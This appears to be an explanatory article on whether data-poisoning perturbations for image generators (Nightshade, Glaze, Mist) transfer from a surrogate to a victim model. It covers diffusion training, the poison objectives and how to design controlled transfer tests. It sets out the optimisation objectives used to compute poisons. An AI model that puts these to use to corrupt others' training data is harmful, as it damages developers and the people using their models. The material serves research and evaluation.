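# Do poisoning attacks on image generators transfer from one model to another?

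## How image generators learn from images and how training data can be poisoned

A text-to-image generator is a model that produces a picture from a written description. Developers train these models on captioned images collected largely from public web pages, so anyone who publishes pictures online has a small influence on what a future model learns. In data poisoning, an attacker exploits this by planting images that make the finished model malfunction, for instance by producing cats when a user types "dog".

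Some poison images look ordinary. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog and changes its pixels by amounts that most people would not notice, so that a model's internal description of the photograph becomes closer to that of a cat. To work out which pixels to change, the attacker needs a model to compute on and uses whichever one is available, called the surrogate model. Somebody else later trains the victim model, which is usually a different one that the attacker has never seen. If the poison also works on the victim model, it transfers. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reported strong transfer between several generators. One possible explanation, the shared feature space claim, is that separately trained generators describe images similarly enough for the same poison to work on all of them. This claim goes well beyond the observed transfer.

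### From a caption to a picture

Most current generators are diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by learning to remove noise. Suppose the training data contain a photograph captioned "a dog running in snow".

The caption goes into a text encoder, a network that turns words into lists of numbers. *Redirecting the Flow* (2026) names CLIP and T5 as typical choices. The photograph goes into an image encoder, which compresses it. This encoder is the first half of an autoencoder, and the second half is a network that restores the picture. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), the encoder turns a grid of pixels, each with three colour values, into a much smaller grid called the latent, with a few numbers at each position. If the encoder shrinks each side eightfold, a 512 by 512 pixel photograph becomes a 64 by 64 grid.

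Next the training program mixes random noise into the latent. The recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, who applied it to pixels:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $z_0$ is the clean latent and $\epsilon$ is the noise, a grid of the same size with every entry drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The step number $t$ runs from 1 to a maximum, which was 1,000 in Ho and colleagues' experiments. $\bar\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as $t$ grows, on a schedule that the developers fix beforehand. The latent is almost intact at low $t$ and has been almost entirely replaced by noise at the highest $t$.

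A denoising network then receives the noisy latent, the step number and the encoded caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training adjusts the network to make this loss small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau(y))\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

The caption is $y$, and $\tau(y)$ is the text encoder's output for it. The denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$ has adjustable weights $\theta$. The double bars with the raised 2 mean the sum of squared differences between the true noise and the estimate, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over training pairs, random noise and random steps.

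To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. The encoded caption guides every step through cross-attention, a mechanism that links regions of the image to words. The decoder, the other half of the autoencoder, then turns the finished latent into pixels.

The denoising network learns from the caption and from $z_0$, the encoder's output for the photograph. The photograph itself does not appear in the loss. An attacker who can change $z_0$ without visibly changing the photograph can therefore poison what the network learns.

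Many newer models use a different objective, flow matching. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as learning a velocity, the direction in which to move a noisy sample from noise to image. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the flow-matching loss is equivalent to the noise-prediction loss with a different weight on each step. The weights can affect how training proceeds, but the network still learns from the same pairing of caption and noisy image.

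### Latent, pixel-space and transformer models

Generators differ in what they remove noise from and in the kind of network that removes it. The two choices are independent, which is easy to miss when a paper describes a "new architecture".

Stable Diffusion XL is a latent diffusion model, which means it works on the encoder's compressed grid. Its denoising network is a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network that shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again. Compression reduces the computation needed for training. Rombach and colleagues estimated that training the strongest pixel-based models of their day took 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. They also pointed out that developers can train one autoencoder and reuse it for many generators. For example, *Lens* (2026) describes a new generator built on the encoder of an existing model, FLUX.2. Two generators with different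 names may therefore have the same encoder.

HiDream-O1-Image, from the company HiDream.ai, is a pixel-space diffusion model. According to *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), it cuts the noisy image into patches and predicts clean patches of pixels directly, without an autoencoder. A poison that works only by misleading an autoencoder would therefore not work on this model. The model does use a separate image encoder, SigLIP-2, to process the reference pictures that users supply for editing, but the pictures it learns to generate do not pass through that encoder.

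Pixel-space models are still a minority. In *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026) call latent diffusion the de facto standard for large systems. They trained a latent and a pixel-space version of the same model on the same data, and the pixel-space version learned more slowly and did not catch up within the same computing budget. To address this, they trained the model in latent space first and then converted it to pixel space, partly using images that the latent model had generated. A model that has no encoder now may therefore have had one for most of its training, so its training history matters when it is used to test whether poisoning transfers.

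Stable Diffusion 3, described by Esser and colleagues, is a diffusion transformer, which uses the kind of network behind most language models. It processes small squares of the latent and pieces of the caption as a single sequence, in which each element can draw on all the others. It still works in the latent space of a pretrained autoencoder, whereas HiDream-O1-Image is a transformer that works directly on pixels. So a poison that succeeds on both Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3 has worked on two different denoising networks, but it may never have been tested on a model without an autoencoder.

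### Features, perturbations and budgets

A feature is a number that a model computes from an image on the way to its output. The features at one stage of the model form a long list, written $F(x)$ for an image $x$. The distance between two images' lists measures how similar the images are at that stage. Researchers call the space of all such lists a feature space.

In an image generator, "features" can mean the latent or the activity inside the denoising network. Rombach and colleagues designed the autoencoder to discard detail that people can hardly perceive and left the diffusion stage to learn meaning, so the latent is closer to a compressed picture than to a list of concepts. Two models could have very similar latents but represent the concept of a dog differently, or the other way round. A claim that generators "share a feature space" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which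 stage it refers to.

A perturbation $\delta$ is a change that the attacker adds to an image $x$ to produce the altered image $x' = x + \delta$. The perturbation budget limits the size of this change, which papers measure in at least two ways.

The simpler measure is the largest change to any colour value, written $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Under a budget of 8, every value can move up or down by as much as 8, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. A photograph of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, so changes too small to notice individually can add up to a large effect on a network. Some papers rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1 and others from −1 to 1, so a budget of 0.03 means roughly 8 steps on the first scale and 4 on the second.

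The other measure is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. It passes the original and the altered image through a network trained to recognise objects, compares the features at several layers, and combines the differences using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Identical images score 0. Shan and colleagues used a budget of 0.07. Compared with a cap on pixel change, LPIPS permits larger changes where people tend to overlook them, such as in busy texture. No formula converts one measure into the other, so when one attack uses an LPIPS budget and another a pixel budget, readers cannot tell from the published numbers alone which was allowed to alter images more.

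### Two kinds of poison

Earlier attacks on image classifiers needed to poison roughly 5 to 20 per cent of the training data. Shan and colleagues argued that a few hundred poisoned images can affect an image generator trained on hundreds of millions, because poison aimed at one word competes mainly with the clean images for that word and closely related words. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public training set of 600 million captioned images, they found that more than 92 per cent of concepts each appear with less than 0.04 per cent of the images, and that even "dog" appears with only about 0.1 per cent.

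The crude way to attack the word "dog" is with mislabelled poison, which pairs an unaltered photograph of a cat with a caption about a dog. "Cat" is the destination concept, the wrong concept toward which the poison pulls the attacked word. Shan and colleagues tested this attack on a latent diffusion model that they trained from scratch on a million image-caption pairs. They measured the attack success rate, the share of generated images judged not to show the requested concept. With 500 poison images per concept, the rate was 82 per cent by human judgement and 77 per cent by an automatic classifier. With 1,000, it was 98 and 92 per cent. They also tested three existing large models, each of which they trained further on 100,000 new images. Those models had seen far more clean examples, but 1,000 mislabelled images still pushed the success rate above 90 per cent.

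Transfer is barely an issue for mislabelled poison. Any competent encoder will represent a picture of a cat as a cat, even if the caption says "dog", so the attacker needs no surrogate model. This makes mislabelled poison a useful baseline for other attacks. But the mismatch is obvious, and data collectors commonly run automatic checks designed to catch captions that don't match their pictures.

Feature-space poison pairs a photograph of, for example, a dog with a caption that mentions a dog, but adds a small perturbation that moves the photograph's features toward those of a cat. On the surrogate model, the effect is close to that of mislabelling, because training pairs cat-like features with the word "dog". When Shan and colleagues computed the poison on a clean copy of the victim model, about 100 images were enough, less than a fifth of what mislabelling required.

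The same photograph may be used to train a victim model with a different encoder. If that encoder also returns something cat-like, the poison has transferred. If it returns something dog-like, the model has just received another slightly grainy but correctly captioned picture of a dog to train on. Most of the dispute about transfer is about which of these happens, and how often.

Protective perturbations resemble poison but serve another purpose. Glaze, from the same University of Chicago group that made Nightshade, alters an artist's pictures so that a model fine-tuned on them fails to capture the style. Such fine-tuning typically uses 10 to 20 works by one person, most of which will have been altered, whereas poison aimed at a base model has to outweigh much more clean data. Shan and colleagues tried Glaze's alterations as poison against single concepts and needed 800 images, about as many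 as with plain mislabelling. Evidence that a protective perturbation transfers to another model is therefore weak evidence that poison does.

### Who needs the answer, and the state of the tools

Whether poisoning transfers matters most directly to artists. Someone who publishes an altered drawing cannot know which company will copy it or what model that company will train, so without transfer the effort is wasted. Glaze and Nightshade, which make such alterations, have been downloaded almost nine million times in total, according to a 2025 University of Cambridge news release. For companies that train on scraped data, transfer determines whether poison computed on somebody else's old open model is a threat. HiDream.ai drew on public web collections, and the filters it lists remove unsafe, unattractive, watermarked and heavily compressed pictures, but none of them targets perturbations. Security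 researchers want to know how much an attacker can do without access to the victim's model, and they also build countermeasures. One of these, LightShed, detected Nightshade's alterations with 99.98 per cent accuracy and could remove them, according to the Cambridge release.

Both tools are still available. Glaze's front page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, lists Glaze 2.2 for Windows as the newest release, with support for Nvidia's 50-series graphics cards. The developers first released Glaze in March 2023. It is free, but they say they keep the source closed to make attacks harder. The browser version, WebGlaze, is open by invitation to artists who do not use generative AI. The developers released the previous version, 2.1, in response to a published attack that adds heavy noise to a protected image and has a diffusion model repaint it. In their note on that attack, they say their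 protection will probably not be perfect.

Nightshade has changed much less. The download page for Nightshade (2024) offers version 1.0 for Windows, from January 2024, and version 1.0.2 for Mac, a bug fix from that April. In the January release note, the developers wrote that they were testing a tool that would combine Nightshade with Glaze. In their user guide, they advise artists who want to use both to run Nightshade first, and warn that the two interfere with each other somewhat. The Windows version is two months older than the Stable Diffusion 3 paper and more than two years older than HiDream-O1-Image.

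## Setting up a fair test of transfer

Poison transfers if a fixed number of poison images, computed on the surrogate within a stated perturbation budget, make the victim fail at the attacked word more often than the same number of harmless images would. How much such a result proves depends on how different the victim is from the surrogate.

### Steps of difference

Tests of transfer range from the smallest step, to another checkpoint (a saved set of weights) from the same model family, up to the largest, to a commercial system whose design is secret.

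| What differs in the victim | What success would show | What success would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Only the checkpoint | The poison still works after some further training | Whether it works outside the family |
| The denoising network, with the same encoder | Different networks learn the same wrong link from the same latents | Whether another encoder would produce those latents |
| The encoder, which somebody trained separately | The perturbation misleads an encoder that the attacker did not use | Whether the two denoising networks represent concepts alike |
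| The victim has no encoder | The attack does not need an autoencoder in the victim | Whether the victim owes its weakness to earlier training in latent space |
| The training data | The poison does not depend on one collection of pictures | Whether it works on another architecture |
| Unknown, in a closed commercial system | The attack worked on that product at that time | Which part of the product it exploited |

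Each step in the table is larger than the one above it, except that training data can differ at any step. Developers reuse encoders, so a tester has to look up which components the two models share.

Changing one thing at a time also helps. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) did this with attacks on image classifiers, models that sort pictures into fixed categories. One attack succeeded in 92 per cent of trials under its original conditions, but in 51 per cent under common training practices such as flipping and cropping the pictures at random. Another fell from 88 to 19 per cent. If the victim models had also had a new architecture, researchers might naturally have blamed it for these drops.

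Research on classifiers also shows that testing only closely related models can overstate transfer. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) computed perturbations on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and counted how many of the pictures that fooled it also fooled other models. With a standard attack, 49 per cent fooled DenseNet-121, which is also convolutional and has similar shortcut connections. Only 12 per cent fooled Inception-v3, a convolutional network of a different design, and 2 per cent fooled a vision transformer. The paper concluded that earlier studies, which had mostly tested convolutional networks, often overestimated transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with another attack from ResNet-50, which fooled a convolutional network 58 per cent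 of the time and a transformer 14.5 per cent. These perturbations fool a finished classifier and don't poison anything, so the percentages don't apply to generators, but a poisoning test that uses only closely related generators also risks overestimating transfer.

### Three outcomes that papers call transfer

Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested protective perturbations at several of these steps in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*. They computed the perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested them on that model, on Stable Diffusion 2.0, and on editors from other developers, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini. This is a sensible design, but in those tests they measured whether people could still edit the pictures and did not train any model on them.

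Poisoning a generator in the full sense means corrupting a base model so that it fails on the attacked word for everyone who uses it. Shan and colleagues tested for this outcome.

Glaze is meant to spoil a fine-tuned copy of a model, which is easier than poisoning the base model and leaves the base model unchanged for everyone else. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (Ye, Chen and Wang, 2025) compared eight protective perturbations on such copies, using four altered pictures for each person or artist.

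Disrupting an edit involves no training. A user gives a finished model an altered picture and an instruction, and the perturbation is supposed to ruin the result. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) studied only this case in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, partly because editing a picture without permission in this way takes the least skill and computing power. This is also the easiest case for outsiders to test on a closed commercial system, because they cannot add a known amount of poison to the company's training data or train a matching model without the poison for comparison.

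A perturbation that merely scrambles the latent could ruin an edit but have little effect on a base model trained on it. Disrupting an edit only requires making one picture's features wrong, in any direction, whereas corrupting a base model requires many perturbations that push in the same direction, consistently enough to outweigh the clean pictures of the concept.

Zhao and colleagues point out that an editor that differs from the surrogate may rebuild the picture without the perturbation. Ordinary training has no such step before the network learns from the picture, so a harmless edit doesn't prove that the same picture would be harmless as training data. A transfer result is therefore hard to interpret unless it is labeled as coming from a base model, a fine-tuned copy or an edit.

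### Controls

A success rate for the transferred poison means little without other rates to compare it with, and the most basic is the rate for a model trained on clean data. Even that model can register attack successes, because generators sometimes draw the wrong thing and automatic classifiers sometimes mislabel a correct picture. In Shan and colleagues' tests, up to 8 per cent of the pictures from unpoisoned models counted as attack successes. Further training can also change a model even without poison, so the clean model should go through the same training as the poisoned one, with the same captions but the unaltered originals of the poison images.

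A fair test should also compare the poison with random noise of equal size, because even noise that nobody designed can affect a model. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an experiment that passed slightly altered pictures through a diffusion model and measured how far the results were from the originals. Random noise with a budget of 8 had almost the same effect as an adversarial perturbation of that size. Tang and colleagues found that edits of protected pictures often followed the instruction more closely than edits of clean ones. They attribute this to diffusion models replacing noisy regions with new content. If they are right, random noise should also make edits follow the instruction more closely, and the perturbation's design contributes little to the effect.

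Random noise can be too weak a control even when it has the same budget as the optimised perturbation. If the budget is 8, random values spread evenly between −8 and 8 have a root-mean-square size of about 4.6, whereas an optimised perturbation that pushes most values to the limit has one close to 8. One solution is to keep the optimised perturbation but randomise the sign of each change, which preserves the size of every change and destroys the optimised pattern. If the budget is in LPIPS, the tester also has to check that the poisoned and control pictures have similar LPIPS scores.

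Mislabelled pictures, which can be made without a surrogate model, give an upper reference point for how well poison can work on the victim. If a few hundred of them fail to corrupt the victim and a feature-space poison also fails, the second failure is not evidence against transfer, because the victim may have needed more poison of any kind.

But ordinary mislabelled pictures are too weak an upper reference for Nightshade, which has a stronger effect per image. One reason is that Nightshade moves each photograph's features toward those of an "anchor image", a typical picture of the destination concept made by a generator. Shan and colleagues also chose captions that focus on the attacked word. A better upper reference is the same number of unaltered anchor images with the same captions.

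Finally, the tester needs poison computed on the victim itself. Without it, a low success rate could mean that the poison did not transfer or that the attack is weak everywhere. Schwarzschild and colleagues made this comparison on classifiers that they fine-tuned on 2,500 pictures, 25 of them poisoned. An attack called Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85 per cent of trials when the victim used the same network used to compute the poison, and in 8.5 per cent on networks that the attacker had not seen. Judged by the 8.5 per cent alone, the attack would have looked weak, when in fact it was strong but transferred badly.

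### Whether the destination concept appears

Suppose the poison pulls "dog" toward "cat", and the victim now answers a request for a dog with a brown smear. The attack has succeeded in the untargeted sense, because the requested concept is missing. It has failed in the targeted sense, because there is no cat. For $N$ generated pictures $g_1,\dots,g_N$, a classifier $c$, a requested concept $C$ and a destination concept $A$, the two rates are:

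$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[c(g_i)\neq C] \qquad\qquad T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[c(g_i)=A]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Every picture that counts toward $T$ also counts toward $U$, so $T$ cannot exceed $U$.

An attack can have a specific target but be scored only with an untargeted measure. For example, the success rate that Shan and colleagues report for Nightshade is $U$. Some protective perturbations for fine-tuning use a targeted calculation only to do more damage. *Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, 2025) describes Mist this way, because it steers the model toward a chaotic pattern rather than another recognisable subject. Lee and colleagues also quote the developers of an earlier method, who tried to redirect a fine-tuned copy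 from one person's face to another's and conceded that "Targeted methods perform poorly". Lee and colleagues report better results with a method that takes the whole course of fine-tuning into account, but their evidence is still about fine-tuned copies.

For the shared feature space claim, $T$ is the more informative rate. If the victim represents the altered dog photographs much as the surrogate does, it should learn to draw cats, whereas smears could also come from general damage. A tester should report both rates and compare $T$ with how often the destination turns up by accident. Shan and colleagues' classifier chose among 91 objects, so if its errors were spread evenly over the other 90, each would receive about 1 per cent of them. The random-alteration control gives a better estimate of the accidental rate, because real errors are uneven and a blurry dog is more likely to be classified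 as a cat than as a toaster.

### Repeated runs

Pictures are cheap to generate once a model exists. Shan and colleagues produced 1,000 by default to score an attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues use the usual formula for the standard error of a success rate $\hat p$ over $n$ independent trials:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With a success rate of 80 per cent and 1,000 trials, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. But 1,000 pictures from one poisoned model are not independent trials of the attack, because they all depend on the same poison images, pair of concepts and training run. If the attack tends to either succeed or fail on a whole model, then $n$ is closer to the number of trained models. With 10 models, the standard error is almost 13 points. Changing the random seed when generating pictures, as Tang and colleagues did with five seeds for edits, does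 not help, because the model and the perturbation stay the same.

Additional training runs take a lot of computing time. Shan and colleagues needed eight days on one high-end graphics processor for each model they trained from scratch. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials for most of their tests on small classifiers, and chose the pictures and categories at random each time. Some of the papers they re-examined had used 30 or 50 trials, largely or entirely on one pair of categories, such as frog and airplane. Success rates changed greatly when the pairs were random.

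Even a precise average can hide large differences between attacks. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 900 attacks on a classifier, each aimed at making it mistake a particular picture of a plane for something else, and repeated each attack eight times. The average success rate was 79 per cent. About 59 per cent of the attacks worked every time, while 17 per cent worked less than 40 per cent of the time. For generators, this is a reason to publish results for each pair of concepts and use the same pairs in every condition. Otherwise, a surrogate might look good because it was tested on easier pairs.

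### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A tester continues training one base model, the victim, under four conditions. In each condition, the tester trains 25 copies, each with a different attacked word, and averages their untargeted success rates.

| Pictures added to the training data (invented) | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 8% |
| Pictures with random alterations of equal size | 20% |
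| Poison computed on the surrogate | 50% |
| Poison computed on the victim | 80% |

Dividing 50 by 80 gives 62.5 per cent, which is too generous, because some failures would have happened anyway. Subtracting the clean rate from both gives 42 out of 72, or 58 per cent. But the random alterations alone raised the failure rate from 8 to 20 per cent, and that increase is no evidence that the designed part of the poison transferred. The better baseline is therefore the random-alteration rate. If $p_S$ is the rate for poison computed on the surrogate, $p_V$ the rate for poison computed on the victim and $p_R$ the rate for random alterations, the retained effect is:

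$$R = \frac{p_S - p_R}{p_V - p_R} = \frac{50-20}{80-20} = 0.5$$

Half of the attack's effect transfers to the other model. This assumes, as a simplification, that the effects of noise and design are additive.

Now suppose that the success rates of the 25 copies within each condition have a standard deviation of 20 points. Each average then has a standard error of $20/\sqrt{25} = 4$ points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of $R$ is approximately:

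$$\text{SE}(R) \approx \frac{\sqrt{s_S^2 + R^2 s_V^2 + (1-R)^2 s_R^2}}{p_V - p_R} = \frac{\sqrt{16+4+4}}{60} \approx 0.08$$

Here $s_S$, $s_V$ and $s_R$ are the standard errors of the three rates, all equal to 4. A range of 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95 per cent range from about 34 to 66 per cent. With only 5 copies per condition, the same formula gives a range from 14 to 86 per cent, and the true uncertainty would be larger because five copies give a poor estimate of the spread. If the tester uses the same words in all four conditions, the errors are no longer independent. Recomputing $R$ many times on random resamples of the words is then better, and often narrows the range.

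The ratio is misleading when the attack hardly works on its surrogate. One attack that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested succeeded in 10 per cent of trials on the surrogate and 9.5 per cent on unseen networks. The ratio is therefore 95 per cent, even though the attack may have had almost no effect to begin with.

Very strong attacks cause the opposite problem because, with enough poison, both versions approach 100 per cent success and $R$ approaches 1, even if the surrogate's poison is much weaker per image. To avoid this, a tester can repeat the comparison with, say, 25, 50, 100 and 200 poison images and report how many each version needs to reach the same success rate.

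## How a poison is computed on one model, and what ties it to that model

An attacker computes a poison from particular parts of the surrogate model, so the poison may fail on a victim model whose corresponding parts respond differently. Researchers encountered this problem with image classifiers several years before Nightshade.

### Feature collisions

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack meant to make a classifier mistake one particular picture, such as a photograph of a fish, for a dog. The attacker cannot change the fish photograph or any labels, so they alter a correctly labelled photograph of a dog until its features nearly match those of the fish. Because the features are so similar, a classifier that learns to call the altered photograph a dog will probably call the fish a dog too.

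If $x$ is the photograph of the dog, $x^*$ is the photograph of the fish and $F$ gives the features, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert F(x+\delta)-F(x^*)\rVert_2^2+\beta\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the distance between the two pictures' features. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the alteration small.

The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each of which used one poisoned photograph and a different target picture. But the attacker knew the victim's exact weights, and the victim retrained only its final layer, so the features could not change. That layer also had more weights than there were training pictures, so the classifier could easily memorise the poison. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a smaller network, its early layers changed and moved the poison's features back to the correct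 class. The attack then needed about 50 poisoned images, each containing a faint copy of the target picture, to succeed up to 60 per cent of the time.

Latent diffusion models are easier to poison in this respect. Developers usually train the denoising network on the output of a frozen autoencoder, as Liang and Wu (2023) point out in *Mist*, so a poison that works against the encoder at the start of training will still work against it at the end.

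### Attacks designed to transfer between classifiers

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, studied attackers who have never seen the victim model. Two pictures can have similar features in one network and very different ones in another, so the researchers computed their poison on many surrogates at once. They also arranged several poisoned pictures around the target in feature space, a looser goal than giving each one the same features as the target. The final layer of a typical classifier separates the classes with flat boundaries, so if it puts all the surrounding pictures in one class, it must put everything between them in that class too, including the target.

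The region between the poisoned pictures is called a convex polytope, which gives the attack its name. For $m$ surrogates with features $F_1,\dots,F_m$ and $k$ poisoned pictures, the attacker minimises:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\lVert F_i(x^*)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij}\,F_i(x_j+\delta_j)\big\rVert_2^2}{\lVert F_i(x^*)\rVert_2^2}$$

For each surrogate, the numbers $c_{ij}$ are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the inner sum is always a point within the polytope. The denominator prevents a surrogate with large feature values from dominating the total. The attacker adjusts both the perturbations and the $c_{ij}$.

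Zhu and colleagues altered five pictures of ships so that a classifier would label a particular picture of a frog as a ship. They computed the changes on 18 surrogate models, training each of six architectures three times. Feature collisions computed on the same surrogates never succeeded more than 50 per cent of the time, while their polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more on most victims. When all the victim's layers were retrained, the attack almost never worked until they computed it on several layers of each surrogate. It then succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time against architectures that were among the surrogates, but still transferred poorly to GoogLeNet, whose design was less similar to theirs.

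The polytope calculation meets its objective once the target is just inside the polytope, where a small difference in the victim's features can put it outside again. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) therefore fixes every $c_{ij}$ at $1/k$, which draws the target to the centre. This raised the average success rate by about 18 percentage points when the victim retrained all its layers. A refined version, which also averages each surrogate's features over several random variations of the network, raised it by about 27 points in that case and by about 7 points when the victim retrained only its final layer.

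These gains depended on the attacker having the victim's training data. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained the surrogates and the victims on separate pictures, both attacks succeeded only 20 to 25 per cent of the time, and centring the target hardly helped. The two sets of pictures still came from the same collection and showed the same ten kinds of object, so the training data of two companies' image generators could easily differ more.

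Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the attacks with only one surrogate and a much smaller perturbation budget, 8 colour steps instead of about 25. Feature collision's success rate fell from 22 per cent on the surrogate to 7 per cent on unseen architectures, and the convex polytope attack's fell from 33 to 7 per cent. In a second test with more categories, Bullseye Polytope's fell from 100 to 10.5 per cent. Having only one surrogate probably contributed to these drops, since Aghakhani and colleagues found that attacks transfer better with more surrogates. The small budget cannot explain the drops, because it was the same for the surrogate and the unseen networks.

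### Nightshade's objective

Nightshade applies feature collision to a generator. The attacker starts with ordinary captioned photographs of, say, dogs and uses the surrogate's text encoder to find captions whose meaning is close to the word "dog". The surrogate then generates anchor images of the destination concept from a prompt such as "a photo of a cat". Finally, the attacker pairs each photograph $x$ with one anchor image $x^a$ and computes a perturbation:

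$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert F(x+\delta)-F(x^a)\rVert_2^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\;x+\delta)\le 0.07$$

$F$ is the surrogate's image feature extractor. The expression on the left measures how far the altered dog's features are from the cat's, and the condition on the right limits how different the altered photograph may look from the original. In practice, the calculation adds a penalty whenever the alteration exceeds the limit. The limit may keep the altered dog's features from getting close to the cat's.

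Shan and colleagues write that the feature extractors of image generators learn to reconstruct the original picture. That description fits the encoder of an autoencoder. If $F$ is the encoder, computing the perturbation doesn't involve the denoising network, although that network later learns the wrong link.

Apart from its use of LPIPS, this is the Poison Frogs objective. Nightshade uses one surrogate and one anchor per photograph, so it lacks both changes that helped classifier attacks transfer. But its task is easier in one way, because it only needs many altered photographs to shift a word's learned meaning in roughly the same direction, while a classifier attack has to move one particular picture across a decision boundary.

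In another way the task is harder, because an autoencoder has to keep positions, colours and style to rebuild the picture, while a classifier can discard whatever it does not need to name an object. Changing an autoencoder's features by a given amount therefore takes a larger perturbation, according to *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool. For these reasons, the success rates of classifier attacks are a poor guide to how often Nightshade should transfer.

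### Three points of dependence on the surrogate

**The text encoder** only helps to choose captions. Another model's text encoder might rank them differently, but competent encoders will usually agree on whether a caption is mainly about a dog. The attacker doesn't alter the captions to fool any model. If the chosen captions suit the victim model badly, each picture will probably have slightly less effect on what it learns about the word.

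**The anchor images** show cats as the surrogate typically generates them, and may include a pose or background that it tends to produce. If the victim's typical cat looks different, the poison will match less closely what the victim has learned about cats. This should also weaken the attack but not stop it, because the anchor images still show cats.

Transfer can fail completely at the **feature extractor**. The attacker has made $F(x+\delta)$ resemble the features of a cat image, but the victim uses its own extractor, $F'$, which the attacker's objective doesn't include. If both models use the same encoder, $F'$ is identical to $F$ and this failure doesn't occur. Otherwise, transfer depends on how similarly the two extractors respond to small changes in pixels.

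Suppose an extractor computes a single feature by adding up the 786,432 colour values of a 512 by 512 pixel photograph, each with a plus or a minus sign. An attacker who knows the signs and can change every value by 8 can shift the feature by about 6.3 million. Suppose a second extractor has the same signs for 60 per cent of the values and opposite signs for the rest. Most of the changes cancel out, but its feature still shifts by about 1.3 million, a fifth of the full effect. If the signs match only half the time, as they would by chance, the typical shift is about 7,000, no more than random noise of the same size would cause.

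The example suggests that transfer can be partial, and that a modest similarity between two encoders might preserve much more of the effect than noise would produce. But real encoders are not simple sums, and they have thousands of outputs. Only training a generator on the poisoned images can show whether a fifth of the effect is enough to poison it.

Someone who has both encoders can measure how much of the effect survives before training anything:

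$$q=1-\frac{\lVert F'(x+\delta)-F'(x^a)\rVert_2}{\lVert F'(x)-F'(x^a)\rVert_2}$$

A value of 1 means the altered dog image matches the cat image in the victim's feature space, 0 means it is no closer than before, and a negative value means it is further away. The natural comparison is the value for the surrogate's own encoder, since even that may be well below 1.

Nightshade's tests include a case in which the alterations transferred poorly. Data collectors use filters called alignment models to catch mismatched captions. Shan and colleagues set such a filter so that it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of clean image-caption pairs. It caught 89 per cent of mislabelled poison but only 47 per cent of Nightshade's poison. They attribute this to differences in training, because alignment models learn to match pictures with text and respond more to general content, while a generator's feature extractor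 may respond to fine detail. The alterations may still have had some effect on the alignment model, since 47 per cent is well above the false alarm rate. But if they are right about the cause, how well a poison transfers depends on what the other model learned to do, and success on several autoencoders would be weak evidence of success on models that process images differently.

### Attacking the encoder or the noise prediction

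Glaze uses almost the same objective as Nightshade but replaces the anchor image with a copy of the artwork that a generator has repainted in another style. The copy has the same subject and layout as the original, so the calculation can use its perturbation budget on style.

AdvDM, introduced in *Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), attacks the noise prediction instead and uses no destination concept. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the noise-prediction loss, whereas AdvDM alters the picture to increase it, so that the picture no longer fits what the model could have produced.

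Mist combines the two approaches. If $L$ is the noise-prediction loss, $E$ the encoder and $x^m$ a chosen target picture, it solves:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \ w\,L(x+\delta)-\lVert E(x+\delta)-E(x^m)\rVert_2$$

A large weight $w$ makes Mist behave more like AdvDM, and a small one makes it attack mainly the encoder. The default target picture is a dense pattern of the word "MIST".

| Method | What the calculation tries to achieve | Networks it has to mislead |
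|---|---|---|
| Nightshade | Features like those of another concept | Encoder |
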